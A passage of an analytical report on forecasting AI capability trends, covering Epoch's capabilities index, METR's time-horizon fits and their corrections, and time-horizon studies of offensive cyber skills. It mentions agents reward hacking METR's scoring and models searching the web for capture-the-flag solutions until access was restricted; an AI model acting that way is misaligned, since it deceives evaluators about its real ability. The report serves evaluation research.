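Extending the line by three years gives an ability of around 4.4 in October 2028, a gain of roughly three times the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The researchers call this a naive forecast because it ignores whatever drives the growth. They tested the method by forecasting as if from September 2024, and the line slightly underestimated ability over the following year. They chose that date because it was unfavourable to the method. The first reasoning models came out that month, and every later frontier model in their data was a reasoning model.

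Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it calculates from 41 benchmarks. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues place those two models 0.84 units apart, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year.

Epoch AI also fits a logistic curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. This is the second step of Pimpale and colleagues' method, with the index in place of Elo. If the logit of the score on a benchmark rises by 1 for every 7 points of the index, and the index grows by 14 points a year, a best score of 50% rises to 88% in a year. On a benchmark whose curve is twice as steep, it rises to 98%, which saturates the benchmark.

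### The acceleration in 2024

Two straight lines fit the frontier better than one, though one fits fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a fit to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The index rose by 8.3 points a year up to 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast.

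The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both results come from Epoch's benchmark data. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look. Epoch AI compared a one-line fit with a two-line fit on 2,000 random samples of the frontier models. The two-line fit scored better in about 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra constants.

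The date of the break is much less certain than the acceleration. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so it ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models may still have caused the acceleration. The fit forces the two lines to meet, so if ability jumped when reasoning models arrived, the fit could only approximate the jump by starting the steeper line too early.

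Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared their forecasts on later data, mainly over the next six months. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths results), fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

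Several upward-bending curves, including an exponential and a hyperbola, fit the data almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. Such curves can agree closely for six months but give completely different forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI also notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and maths, which suit reinforcement learning, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

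Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that scores grow by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. If the non-reasoning trend had continued to June 2026, the best model would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, and the difference is more than a year's growth even at the faster rate.

A forecast made after the change would have been much more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI had measured a rate of 15.5 points a year by the end of 2025. Extending Gemini 3 Pro's score at that rate gives 162.6 for the day Claude Fable 5 came out. This is only one comparison over half a year, but it suggests that the line predicts scores well while developers keep improving their models in much the same way.

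The current trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval accounts for errors in the scores and for models that score above or below the line, but not for a change in the line's slope.

### What a point is worth

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that a single value means nothing by itself. In theory, a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions. It also argues that benchmarks are partly a product of the AI models themselves, and that the 2024 acceleration might be a measurement error shared by the ECI and METR's time horizon.

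The objection matters more for claims about acceleration than for forecasts of scores. If you stretch the upper part of the scale, a straight trend will bend upwards, but the curves that convert the index into benchmark scores stretch with it, so the forecast scores stay the same. The assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve fixes the scale. This is a reasonable convention, but ten points near the top still may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points near the bottom.

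A single number also leaves out differences between models that matter for coding agents. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken, Gemini models tended to beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. They excluded results from the many scaffolds built specially for SWE-bench, so the index is closer to a low-elicitation forecast than to a prediction of the public record. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions for maths, software and cyber tasks, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these all share the scale of the general index, so they can't show which field is advancing faster.

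To give their units a practical meaning, Ho and colleagues converted them into METR's time horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula was fitted to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked on the rest. In that check, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By this formula, ability growth of 0.55 units a year doubles the time horizon every four to five months.

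The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives roughly this figure only if a week is counted as 168 hours, so the forecast seems to mean a year or more of ordinary working weeks. The conversion also magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.2 units doubles the time horizon, and the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another.

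## How is the trend in the length of coding tasks fitted?

METR fits two curves to find the trend in models' time horizons. The first relates a model's success rate to task length and gives that model's horizon. The second relates the leading models' horizons to their release dates, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues used tasks from RE-Bench, tasks from a larger collection called HCAST, and 66 new short tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

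METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so if one takes an hour and the other takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using an ordinary average. The geometric mean suits a method that compares times by their ratios, because it treats half and double the typical time as equally far from the middle.

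If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Errors in the times and estimates carry over into the horizons.

### Testing the agents

METR usually runs an agent six to eight times on each task and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Staff then look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a pass by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches help flag suspicious attempts, which several people review before correcting the scores. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. According to METR, testing one model typically takes at least a week or two.

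### From success rates to a horizon

METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the curve it fits to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t. Each model has its own 50% time horizon, h, and its own slope, β, which determines how fast p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from four hours to eight.

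METR fits h and β by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Some tasks are close variants of one another, and METR groups them into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

This kind of fit heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a failure adds 0.69 to the loss if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. A few careless failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve.

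### Why one model has such different horizons

METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Rearranging the formula shows where the gap comes from:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.58. On this curve, the model should complete about 97% of tasks that take a person one minute, 72% of those that take one hour, 43% of those that take eight hours and 28% of those that take 24 hours. If β were 1 and the 50% horizon were unchanged, the 80% horizon would be 72 minutes, and success on 24-hour tasks would fall to 17%.

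So a model's 50% and 80% horizons can improve by very different amounts. If the model fails less often on short tasks but performs the same on long ones, the curve gets steeper and the 80% horizon rises, while the 50% horizon may even fall.

A forecaster also has to decide how reliable an agent must be for the purpose at hand. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability. If both horizons keep doubling every seven months, an 80% horizon that is 10.7 times shorter than the 50% horizon will reach any given length about two years later.

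Many uses require more than 80% reliability. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but this number means little. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### What a horizon measures

A horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent takes or is able to run. If an agent works for days on a thousand separate maths problems that each take a person an hour, METR counts this as a thousand one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could split the work. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

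An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Evidently, much of what makes a task hard for a model isn't reflected in how long the task takes people.

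### From horizons to a doubling time

For the second fit, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and draws a straight line through the points. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by the logarithm of 2. Later results for the original suite, known as TH1, cover 33 models, 17 of which were at the frontier when released.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which simulates having chosen different tasks. METR draws task families at random from the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family, and attempts at each task, in the same way. It fits the curve to this new dataset and repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

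The intervals for single models are wide. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's ran from 110 minutes to over 21 hours. The doubling time is more certain, partly because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If a suite contains many tasks that suit AI models, and this inflates every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 from HCAST and removing 15. It also revised the wording, the human time or both for another 53 tasks. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

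The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's interval, whose upper end fell from about 21 hours to about 12. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows seven of them, with horizons in minutes and intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
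|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

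The new suite gave older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones, which makes progress look faster. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

METR also switched the software that runs its tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To measure the effect of this change, it ran five models on the original tasks with both. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes with Vivaria to 270 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them better. METR attributes only a fairly small part of the overall change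 in horizons to the new software.

### The doubling times compared

METR fitted the trend to three periods with each suite. The yearly growth in the table follows from the doubling time.

| Models released | Original suite: doubling time in days | Growth per year | Time Horizon 1.1: doubling time in days | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196.5, using old results for the earliest models | 3.6-fold |
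| From 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 10-fold | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The two figures for the full period are almost identical, but they aren't independent. METR didn't run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it used their old horizons in both fits. The second fit therefore combines results from two suites, which generally gave different horizons for the later models.

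The figures from 2023 onwards allow a better comparison of the suites, although the sets of models still differ slightly. The doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite. This shorter time lies just inside the interval for the old suite, but METR points out that the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so their results should differ less than that.

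The difference between 196.5 and 88.6 days comes from the choice of years to fit. The two GPT-4 versions in the previous table show how much the starting point can matter. They came out about eight months apart and had almost the same horizon on the new suite. A line from the first to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.0 months, while a line from the second gives 3.8 months. Fitting many models reduces the influence of each starting point, but the fits from 2024 use the fewest models, and METR gives no intervals for them.

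People reporting on METR's work sometimes mix up these figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in the original plot, but Kwa and colleagues reported seven. Four months is close to the Time Horizon 1.1 result for models released since 2023.

### The correction of March 2026

All the horizons and doubling times in the two tables contain an error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. METR's program for fitting each model's success curve had subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which favoured flatter curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a fit from following random noise, but this one distorted the horizons.

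The direction of the error in the 50% horizon depended on the model. A strong model passes most tasks, so the data mostly determine the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task. A weak model fails most tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to a shorter task. METR found that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the penalty had generally made 80% horizons too short.

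The error raised the strongest models' horizons and lowered the weakest models', so it probably made growth look slightly faster than it was. The effect on forecast dates is small, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at a doubling time of 131 days. Still, forecasters shouldn't treat the difference between a horizon from January 2026 and one from after the correction as progress.

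### Twelve hours, or five, or 66

After the correction, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A horizon that doubles every 131 days would take 16 months to grow from 5 hours to 66. METR's David Rein insisted that it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy".

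The suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so there is little data to determine where the curve falls after it passes 50%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already called the suite nearly saturated. METR added the warning about values above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

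Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short ones have a surprising influence on the fitted curve. METR refitted the curve after changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed results were better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to fit failures on easy tasks, so the predicted success rate fell faster as tasks got longer.

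METR then tried 11 other ways to relate task length to success. One assumed that a model fails at least 0.5% of the time even on trivial tasks. Another used no formula and averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. Reasonable methods gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were lower than the official figure.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. Predictions were best when all models had the same slope β, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. METR's figures imply that with a shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over eight hours, which is well inside the interval but makes the jump from earlier models look much smaller.

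The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

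That could mean the newer model had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since the model generally does well on optimisation problems. Either way, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the headline figure. A forecaster should start from the line fitted through many models, because a forecast that starts from the latest point includes all of that point's noise.

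METR also doesn't measure every important model, so the trend line is missing some data points. As of its May 2026 update, METR had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of evaluations focused on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

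The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

Longer tasks address the main weakness of the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate. If a suite contains many tasks that a model fails, the data show where its success rate drops, and the horizon depends less on the formula chosen for the curve. But timing several people on a task costs more the longer the task is. METR already relied on estimated completion times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1.

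New tasks also make the results harder to compare with older ones. The previous change of suite changed GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%, though the model was the same. To extend the Time Horizon 1.1 line with horizons measured on new tasks, a forecaster therefore needs results for older models on those tasks, or has to accept a line that joins two different measurements, as METR did for the models from before 2023.

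### Horizons in other fields

METR has also compared time horizons across other domains, and reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons at any given time. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

If a field has a shorter horizon than software but the same doubling time, it trails software by a fixed delay. With a doubling time of 131 days, even a horizon a thousand times shorter means a delay of only about three and a half years. But if the weaker field's horizon doubled every 196 days, it would take more than five years to reach software's current horizon, and software's horizon would have grown further by then.

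## How is the method applied to cyber tasks?

Several researchers have used METR's method to measure offensive cyber skills, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software or networks. In July 2025, Sean Peters estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Less than a year later, a team that included Peters put it at about three hours. The models improved in between, but most of the increase probably comes from changes in how the researchers measured human time and how much work they let the agents do.

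### Five task sets, one attempt each

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded study by a software engineer named Peters, combines five task sets. The tasks range from trivial to very hard so that curves can be fitted for both weak and strong models.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time per task | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, checked against some timed tasks |
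| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Fastest team in the competition |

The first two sets test single commands. For example, the model has to turn a plain-English request into a command or pick the right one out of four. The other three sets come from capture-the-flag competitions for school students (InterCode-CTF), university students (NYU CTF) and international teams (Cybench).

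Only Cybench came with recorded human times. Peters estimated most of the others, and relied more on an AI model's help as the tasks got longer and more complex. Cybench tasks served as reference points for the NYU tasks and many of the InterCode ones, so any bias in Cybench's times carried over to those estimates.

Each model had one attempt per task. On the competition tasks, it could use its tools at most 15 times (InterCode-CTF) or 25 times (NYU CTF and Cybench). Peters fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, as METR does, and found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every five months.

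The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters found no obvious marking errors and thinks o4-mini was probably lucky on a few tasks. Luck matters a lot here because only 90 of the 552 tasks belong to sets that include tasks longer than ten minutes, and each model tried them once. But o4-mini also marked all the models' answers on the command tasks, including its own, which may have helped it.

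The trend line uses seven models. The two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-3, can only continue text, so Peters gave them zero on all the competition tasks. Their horizons therefore depend on how well they write single commands, while the newest models' horizons depend much more on whether they can break into a system.

At this pace, the horizon would grow from six minutes to a full week (168 hours) in 10.7 doublings, or about four and a half years. Peters wrote that this could take longer, a little over five years. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take about three and a half years.

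### Ten professionals and a larger budget

Peters continued the work at Lyptus Research, a new Australian AI safety organisation. In an announcement for BlueDot Impact's *AI x Cyber Reading Group*, a collaborator describes the resulting research as applying METR's method, grounded in a study of ten professional security practitioners.

Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across frontier models since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The newest frontier models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

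Lyptus kept Peters's five task sets and added CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use real vulnerabilities instead of competition puzzles. The ten professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks. Clark describes these tasks as a new dataset, while The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 291 as the total number of tasks in the study.

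The professionals are very unlikely to have worked through all the tasks. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a call for participants with an AI-generated description, asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work and offered 30 or more hours to people with especially suitable skills. Even if ten people worked 30 hours each, they would have about an hour per task, and a single Cybench task took the fastest team almost 25 hours. Many of the times are therefore probably still estimates, though better informed than those Peters could make alone.

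Lyptus gave the models 2 million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million, according to The Decoder, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, which would take ten months at one doubling every 5.7 months. A forecaster who added the 10.5-hour result to a line fitted at 2 million tokens would count the effect of a larger token budget as ten months of progress.

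The Lyptus researchers take this result as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress. That only follows if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by 3.4, the doubling time would stay the same. AISI has found that recent models do gain disproportionately from higher token limits, which supports the researchers' interpretation, but one model's result isn't enough to estimate how much steeper the trend line should be.

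### The UK institute's narrow suite

AISI estimates horizons from what it calls its narrow cyber suite. The tasks are self-contained and test skills such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). They cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. AISI also has simulated networks, called cyber ranges, in which an agent must carry out a long attack, but it had only two, too few to estimate a horizon.

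The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes 70 narrow tasks that AISI later used to compare models. They range in difficulty from tasks for people without technical training to challenges for experts. The suite used to estimate the horizons is probably similar but may not be identical.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in the horizon suite. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. AISI also says that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed.

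AISI uses an 80% success threshold, so its horizons look shorter than those of Peters and Lyptus. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Converting this to a 50% horizon requires the slope of the model's success curve. With a slope β of 1, the 50% horizon would be 64 minutes. If the curve were as flat as METR's original one for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would be nearly three hours.

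AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The fixed limit and a simple scaffold keep results comparable over time, but the results understate what someone with more money could get from the same model. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that.

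The suite also has only six tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt within the token limit, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can't measure how long their horizons are. A different choice of six tasks could also have moved the estimates considerably in either direction.

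| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Fastest teams on Cybench, estimates elsewhere | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 tool uses on competition tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success threshold | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Horizon | 6 minutes (best models of mid-2025) | 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex), 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
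| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 (February 2026 estimate) |

AISI's doubling time had been 8 months in its November 2025 estimate, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends.

### From six minutes to three hours

GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten months after o3. At Peters's doubling time, a six-minute horizon would have grown to about 24 minutes over that period, but Lyptus's figure is eight times as long. Progress alone could explain Lyptus's figure only if horizons had doubled every two months, far faster than any of the three studies found.

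The definition of a horizon helps explain the gap. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical paper on METR's plot, defines a horizon relative to a particular pool of tasks, each with its own human time. Changing the pool or the way people are timed changes what the horizon measures, even for the same model. Lyptus changed both, as well as the limits on the agents.

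The choice of human times may matter most. Peters mainly used the times of the fastest teams in international competitions, whereas Lyptus asked working professionals. A commenter pointed out that a typical expert would need longer than the fastest team, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between the six-minute horizon and METR's results for software. If a professional takes four times as long as the winning team, the same model's horizon rises from six minutes to 24.

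The limits on the agents also differed a lot. Finding a weakness usually means trying many things that don't work, and an agent with only 25 tool uses can try few of them on a task that took a winning team hours. In Lyptus's own test, five times as many tokens made the horizon 3.4 times longer. A factor of four from the human times and a factor of two from looser limits would together account for the eightfold gap. Both factors are guesses, but they are plausible.

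The number of attempts probably explains less. Averaging over several attempts makes the estimate of a model's horizon more precise, but not higher on average. The estimate rises only if the researcher counts a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds. Peters's use of single attempts therefore made the six-minute figure noisier but did not bias it downward.

Peters considered it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, since the competitions and many of their solutions are public. Several models also searched the web for solutions until Peters restricted their access. Both problems make a horizon too long, so they can't explain why Peters's was so short.

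Lyptus's figures may be more inflated, because newer models have had more time to learn from the same public task sets. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that models may also improve by learning the format of capture-the-flag tasks, even if they have never seen the specific tasks in the test. It argues that this risk grows with a benchmark's age and the amount of public material about it. Part of a rising trend could therefore come from models' growing familiarity with the test.

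Peters cites analyses in which leaked tasks raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on some benchmarks and had no effect on others. Suppose a model's true success rate at some task length is 36%, and having seen leaked tasks raises it to 50%. Its measured horizon is then 1.8 times too long if β is 1, and 2.7 times too long if the curve is as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. At Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling time, the error would look like five to eight months of progress.

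### Whose time counts?

Timing people is also difficult for coding tasks, but a competent programmer can usually make steady progress on a clearly described job. In a security exercise, progress depends heavily on whether the person recognises the weakness. Someone who doesn't know the right technique might search for days or never find it. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) asked human teams how they had kept up with AI agents in a competition. The players credited their long experience, which had made them familiar with the standard techniques.

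Attacks also give less feedback along the way than coding tasks. Peters suggests they are usually more brittle, because one wrong step can make the whole attempt fail with little sign of the cause, while a programmer can run the code and debug it.

This makes the average sensitive to who takes part and how the researcher treats failures. METR averages only the successful times, so if a specialist solves an exercise in one hour and nine other professionals give up after eight, it counts as a one-hour task. In its call for participants, Lyptus promised tasks matched to each person's skills, which should reduce failures. But the times then come from specialists in the right field, and an organisation under attack may not have one.

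Submission times in competition records are a poor measure of how many hours of work a challenge took, because a team may split up the work or leave the challenge until late in the event. Hack The Box, which runs such competitions, instead measures how long the median participant takes from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. That time includes meals, sleep and work on other challenges.

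Petrov and Volkov used this kind of measurement at Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box competition held in March 2025 with over 8,000 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and ranked 859th. Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour, ten times what Peters found for models released slightly later. The agents were also better prepared, because the team behind the best one had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold.

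It isn't entirely clear whose time the one-hour figure measures. The text refers to the median participant, but the chart label refers to the top 1% of human teams. Petrov and Volkov also calculated the horizon with different cut-offs for which teams count as experts, and the estimates stayed within the same order of magnitude. That is reassuring about the rough scale, but a threefold difference would still shift a forecast by about eight months if the horizon doubles every five months.

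Some benchmarks don't measure tasks in hours. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) notes that BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities, relies on dollar amounts. These may be a better guide to a vulnerability's importance, but they can't be converted into working time at a fixed rate.

The time a real attack takes also depends on who is defending the system. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests probably now need active human defenders, because agents have outgrown simpler settings, but warn that the results will then depend on the defenders' skill. The same network might take an attacker an afternoon or a month, so a task of this kind has no single human completion time.

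### Similar doubling times, different levels

As with METR's tasks, multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, but it shifts the date when agents are forecast to reach a given horizon. If professionals take eight times as long as the fastest teams on every task, and the doubling time is five months, forecasts based on the two sets of times would differ by three doublings, or 15 months.

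The doubling time does change if the ratio depends on task length. Suppose the winning team needs half as long as a professional on a one-hour task, but only a quarter as long on a 16-hour task, because its members can divide the work. If an agent's horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours measured by professionals' times, it grows from 30 minutes to 4 hours measured by the winning teams' times. That is four doublings by the first measure and three by the second, so a doubling time of six months by the first is eight months by the second.

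Peters's doubling time of 5 months and Lyptus's of 5.7 also agree less than they appear to, because Peters's covers the years since 2019 and Lyptus's only those since 2024. Over the longer period, Lyptus found 9.8 months. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the oldest models. Extending Peters's line back from six minutes in mid-2025 to the release of GPT-2 gives about a thirtieth of a second, which is shorter than any task in the study. According to The Decoder, Lyptus's estimate for GPT-2 was 30 seconds. That estimate strongly affects a slope fitted since 2019, even though planning for the next few years doesn't require knowing how well GPT-2 could hack.

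These choices lead to very different forecasts of when the horizon will reach 40 hours. Starting from six minutes in mid-2025 and doubling every five months, it gets there around the end of 2028. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, it gets there in late 2027 if the starting point is Claude Opus 4.6's 3.2 hours, and around January 2027 if it is the 10.5 hours of GPT-5.3 Codex with the larger budget. With Lyptus's longer doubling time of 9.8 months, a horizon of 3.2 hours grows to 40 hours by early 2029.

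Comparing models on the same tasks avoids much of this uncertainty, because errors in the human times for those tasks largely cancel out. Lyptus found that GLM-5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI, using its own tasks, found that newer open-weight models lagged by four to seven months. A forecaster can therefore be more confident in estimating when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model than in estimating when any model will manage a week-long attack.

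## What must stay true for the trend to continue?

To predict when agents will manage a month-long coding job or a week-long cyberattack, forecasters have to extend the trend beyond existing results. They assume that growth will keep the same mathematical form, that the years used to fit the trend resemble the years ahead, and that the causes of past progress will persist. AI models now also help build their successors, so forecasters have to estimate how much that will speed up progress.

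### The shape of the curve

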